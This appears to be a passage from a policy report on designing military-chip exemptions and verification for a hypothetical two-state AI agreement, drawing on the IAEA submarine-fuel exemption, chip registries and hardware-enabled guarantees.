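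Suppose B finds the converted warehouse, with its 20,000 undeclared commercial chips. Under a silent exemption, A can reply that the building is military, and B has to prove who runs it and for whom. Under a notified exemption, that reply works only if A gave notice. But if the notice gave only a total number of chips, A can say that these are among the 150,000 it reported, and B could refute this only by finding more than 150,000 military chips. A could avoid this problem by giving a neutral agency a sealed list of exempt sites. The agency would tell B whether a particular building was on the list, and would limit how many buildings B could ask about so that B couldn't check every one in the country. Under a full listing, B has to show only that the chips exist and that A didn't list them.

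In the earlier example, civilian reports alone left B's intelligence agencies unable to account for 100,000 to 300,000 of A's chips, and a military total reduced that to between 0 and 150,000. A full listing doesn't narrow the range further, because the uncertainty comes from B's estimate of A's whole stock. But it would make the figures harder to fake, because B could compare the chips declared at each military site with the site's power supply.

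A silent exemption gives A's defense ministry no practice in reporting. A notified exemption gives it some, because the ministry has to count its chips every year and somebody has to sign the figure. A full listing gives it more, but the only thing left to disclose would be what the models do, and counting chips does little to prepare the ministry for that.

False assurance is most likely under a silent exemption, because readers can mistake a missing figure for zero. A stated figure, such as 150,000, prevents that mistake, but readers may forget that no inspector has checked it. Under a full listing, readers may assume that outsiders know what happens at every listed site. Careful wording of the yearly conclusions would help with all three designs.

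The last row shows a drawback of the notified exemption. If B accepts A's notices year after year, A's generals can claim B's approval more plausibly than if the agreement had left military development out. In return, B can see whether the exempt sector is growing. In the earlier model, reporting did harm once more than about 13% of all development had moved to the exempt sector, and a shift of that size should show up in the military total. A full listing removes most of the reason to move, since A has to list the chips either way. Companies might still want to move if the civilian rules also required them to report test results and incidents.

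### The exemption for submarine fuel

Since the early 1970s, nuclear safeguards have included an exemption that states can use if they give notice. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promised not to build any, and they must put all nuclear material in peaceful use under safeguards. The treaty doesn't stop them from using uranium to power a warship. Under Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement (Article 14 in many states' own agreements), a state may power submarines with material that would otherwise need safeguards, provided it makes an arrangement with the IAEA, as the agency explained in Australia's case (IAEA, 2023).

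The state first tells the IAEA about the planned activity and confirms that the material will not go into weapons. The two then agree, as far as they can, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA consents only to the timing, procedures and reporting, without approving the military activity or learning secret details about it.

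A and B could copy most of this. A would report how many chips were leaving the civilian list, when it expected them back, and how many exempt chips it now had in total. Nuclear material in these states is normally under safeguards before anyone exempts it, so the IAEA knows how much there was to begin with. But A's army could buy chips straight from the factory, and those chips would never appear on the civilian list. The duty to notify would therefore have to cover purchases as well as transfers.

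### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

Australia told the IAEA in September 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help under the AUKUS pact. The submarines' reactors will use weapons-grade uranium, sealed in for the life of the submarine. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or make its own submarine fuel, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. The fuel will arrive in welded units, and nobody could use it in a weapon without chemical plants that Australia doesn't have and says it won't seek. The partners may not transfer the fuel until Australia has an Article 14 arrangement.

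That arrangement is still unfinished. In June 2026, the Australian Permanent Mission said the talks were continuing, after another round in March. The FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) reports that the three partners told the IAEA's Board in September they would bring the arrangement to it once Australia and the agency had agreed on it. The reporting has gone better than the negotiation. The European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025) welcomed the fact that Australia had supplied the required information.

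Brazil is developing its own submarine, with low-enriched fuel and some French help on construction. Its arrangement comes under Article 13 of the agreement it shares with Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA, which provides for "special procedures". The IAEA (2024) reports that it visited the facilities in 2022 and proposed checks that would protect sensitive information while showing that Brazil had not diverted any material. Brazil sent preliminary information about the planned facilities in May 2023. By November 2025 the talks had sped up and inspectors were regularly verifying design information, according to a statement by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *IAEA11月理事会(議題5(e) 海軍原子力推進(ブラジル))ステートメント* (2025). In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, Rauf (2026) writes that Brazil's discussions have reportedly made more initial progress than Australia's, but that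 other states still have no clear picture of the procedures.

South Korea has now joined them. It formally asked for Article 14 consultations in September 2026 and hopes to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

### Objections to the submarine exemption

Rauf, a former IAEA official, calls paragraph 14 a loophole that will put thousands of kilograms of enriched uranium outside the agency's accounts. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one bomb. An objection that the IAEA circulated puts the AUKUS fuel at 4 tonnes, enough for 160 bombs. Australia replies that it couldn't turn the fuel into bombs without building new plants. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse Australia's commitments. It could, but building the plants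 would take time, and other countries would have a chance to notice. A faces no such delay, because a chip taken off the civilian list can train a military model the same day.

Rauf also objects that inspectors lose continuity of knowledge, meaning their unbroken record of where the material is and in what form. The loss is worse in one way with chips, because inspectors can measure how much uranium is left when it comes back, but when A's army returns 20,000 chips, they can't learn anything about the models those chips trained by counting them. The army can keep those models after the exemption ends.

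Another worry is precedent. South Korea's request came after Australia's and Brazil's, although the order doesn't prove that the earlier requests prompted it. The Australian Permanent Mission says it isn't trying to set a model for others. A and B would probably do better to write standard terms into their agreement, because otherwise they would use each notice to argue for a looser one.

States also disagree about who should set the terms of monitoring. Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026) reports that at the November 2026 Board meeting, China's ambassador said the Board and all member states should settle how the IAEA monitors South Korea's submarine fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. The AUKUS partners likewise defend confidential talks followed by a report to the Board.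 Both sides have a point, since a navy won't negotiate its secrets in front of 35 governments and other states can hardly trust terms they haven't seen. A and B could avoid much of this dispute by publishing the procedure and keeping only the individual notices confidential.

Paragraph 14 shows that states can agree on the wording of a notified exemption. It doesn't yet show how well such an exemption works, because five years after Australia's announcement, neither Australia nor Brazil had reported a finished arrangement.

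### Tracking chips and separating sites

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examine what states could verify if treaties had to cover even secret military uses of AI. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. States would need special-purpose hardware in the data centers and a shared data center, checked by both sides, that could run tests without exposing private information. Even then, detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to verify.

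They also point out that strict rules on just one part of the AI supply chain can be useful. For A and B, the best candidate is probably chip sales. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centers. They think good supply-chain tracking would be enough to enforce a cap on a country's total data center compute, without any special hardware on the chips. A and B don't have a cap, but how much B can learn from either kind of exemption is limited by how well it can estimate A's stock, and the same tracking would improve that estimate. Chip makers already keep sales records, but the international registry would be new.

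Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could evade tracking by letting some chips "go missing", sending them to a secret data center and blaming ordinary losses. If 1% of A's 900,000 declared chips disappeared every year, A would have 27,000 missing chips after three years, more than the warehouse holds. The agreement would have to set an allowance for losses and require A to explain any losses above it.

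Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. This needs no new technology and would help most with a full listing. A might refuse to let inspectors count chips at an air base, where they would see the air defenses, but accept a count at a military data center twenty kilometers away. The army would have to pay for new buildings and cables, and the data center would be easier to find and bomb. Separation also matters under a silent exemption, because B can't draw conclusions from a civilian site that also does some of the army's work. But many armies will want to rent commercial capacity because it is cheaper than building their own.

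### Checking civilian chips for military work

If A reports 800,000 civilian chips, B also needs some assurance that the army isn't using them. Aarne and Petrie discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would put a second, secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could confirm facts about the chip's work, such as the size of a training run or which tests a model passed, without revealing the model. In some versions it could also block work that breaks agreed rules.

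The processor would be much less help in recognizing military work. Aarne and Petrie note that it would be hard for a chip to detect whether it was controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. The processor might detect some narrow categories, such as training on dangerous biological data. It could also help account for computing time. If nearly all the significant work in a data center had a verifiable record, B could rule out a large hidden training run there, but B still couldn't tell whether a small, recorded run was for a retailer or the artillery.

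The same hardware might be more useful on the military side. Aarne and Petrie imagine military data centers with no connection to outside networks that would release only short, verifiable statements that the site was following the rules. Under a full listing, A's air base could confirm that it had 20,000 chips and had trained nothing above an agreed size. This would reveal more than the three designs, which keep the content of military work secret, but far less than an inspection.

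Neither state would trust a security processor that the other had built. One suggestion is to use two, one from each side, and have the device lock if their outputs differ. An international body could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If it sampled one in every thousand and someone had tampered with a thousand devices, it would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of those.

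Companies already sell security processors and tamper-resistant casings, and states could use these for an interim standard. A version that rival armies would trust still needs development, and Aarne and Petrie regard its use in weapons as speculative. Even a perfect device would reveal nothing about chips without one. If the device could only verify and not block anything, A could stop the verification at any time, although B would notice.

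### Phasing in and reviewing the exemption

Some of these tools don't exist yet, so A and B could adopt the designs one after another. Harack and colleagues include gradual implementation among their recommended practices. A and B might start with civilian reports, add a rounded military total in the third year, and move to a full listing in the sixth if the hardware is ready. They might stop after the first step, so the agreement should set dates for the later ones.

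A scheduled review would force both governments to revisit the exemption. The preamble to the 1963 test ban promised further talks but set no date, and a comprehensive treaty took another 33 years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, had an initial term of 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely and also set a target of finishing the test ban talks by 1996, which the negotiators met. Those talks were already under way, so the deadline was probably only part of the reason they finished on time.

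The agreement also has to specify what happens if the review fails. If the exemption continues, A can keep it by refusing to change anything. If the exemption lapses, A has to choose between a full listing and leaving. Suppose the agreement is worth 20 to A with the exemption and nothing if A leaves. A will accept a full listing if that is worth 5 to it, but will leave if it is worth minus 5, and B will then lose the civilian reports too. New START had a fixed end date, and its binding limits ended when it lapsed in 2026.

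A milder rule would make each notice expire after two years. A could renew it by filing a current number. Otherwise, the chips would go back on the civilian list and A would have to declare their sites. Better algorithms will eventually make the 5,000-chip threshold too high, so the review should also cover technical thresholds, which Aarne and Petrie think states should monitor and renegotiate.

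### What a single total gives away

Even one number has military value. If A reports 150,000 military chips and B believes it, B learns that A has fewer than its best estimate of 200,000. A might fear looking weak, as Soviet leaders did when they resisted inspections. If the true number were 290,000, A might instead fear that B would start buying chips to catch up.

B can learn more from a series of totals. A jump from 150,000 to 250,000 in one year would suggest that A was preparing something. B wants the totals partly for this warning, and A's generals may refuse to give them for the same reason. Harack and colleagues call this kind of conflict the transparency-security tradeoff.

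Under New START, the United States and Russia published totals for their nuclear forces, so rivals can sometimes accept this much disclosure. But paragraph 14 binds only states without nuclear weapons, so the United States and China don't have to report the fuel in their own submarines to the IAEA. Those two countries are the most likely parties to an AI agreement, and neither has accepted a comparable duty to report military chips.

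A and B could make the number less revealing by rounding it or publishing it a year late. A late figure would still help B estimate A's stock but would give less warning of a sudden buildup. The two could also exchange totals at the same moment so that neither could adjust its figure after seeing the other's. A could give the total only to B, but then its own parliament and public would learn nothing from it.

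B still has to decide how hard to press for the total. Suppose the silent exemption is worth 30 to B, as before, and a notified exemption is worth 45. If A might walk away, B should make the total a condition of signing only if the chance that A will agree is above two thirds (30 ÷ 45). If A would still sign with the silent exemption after refusing the notified one, B loses little by asking for the total first.
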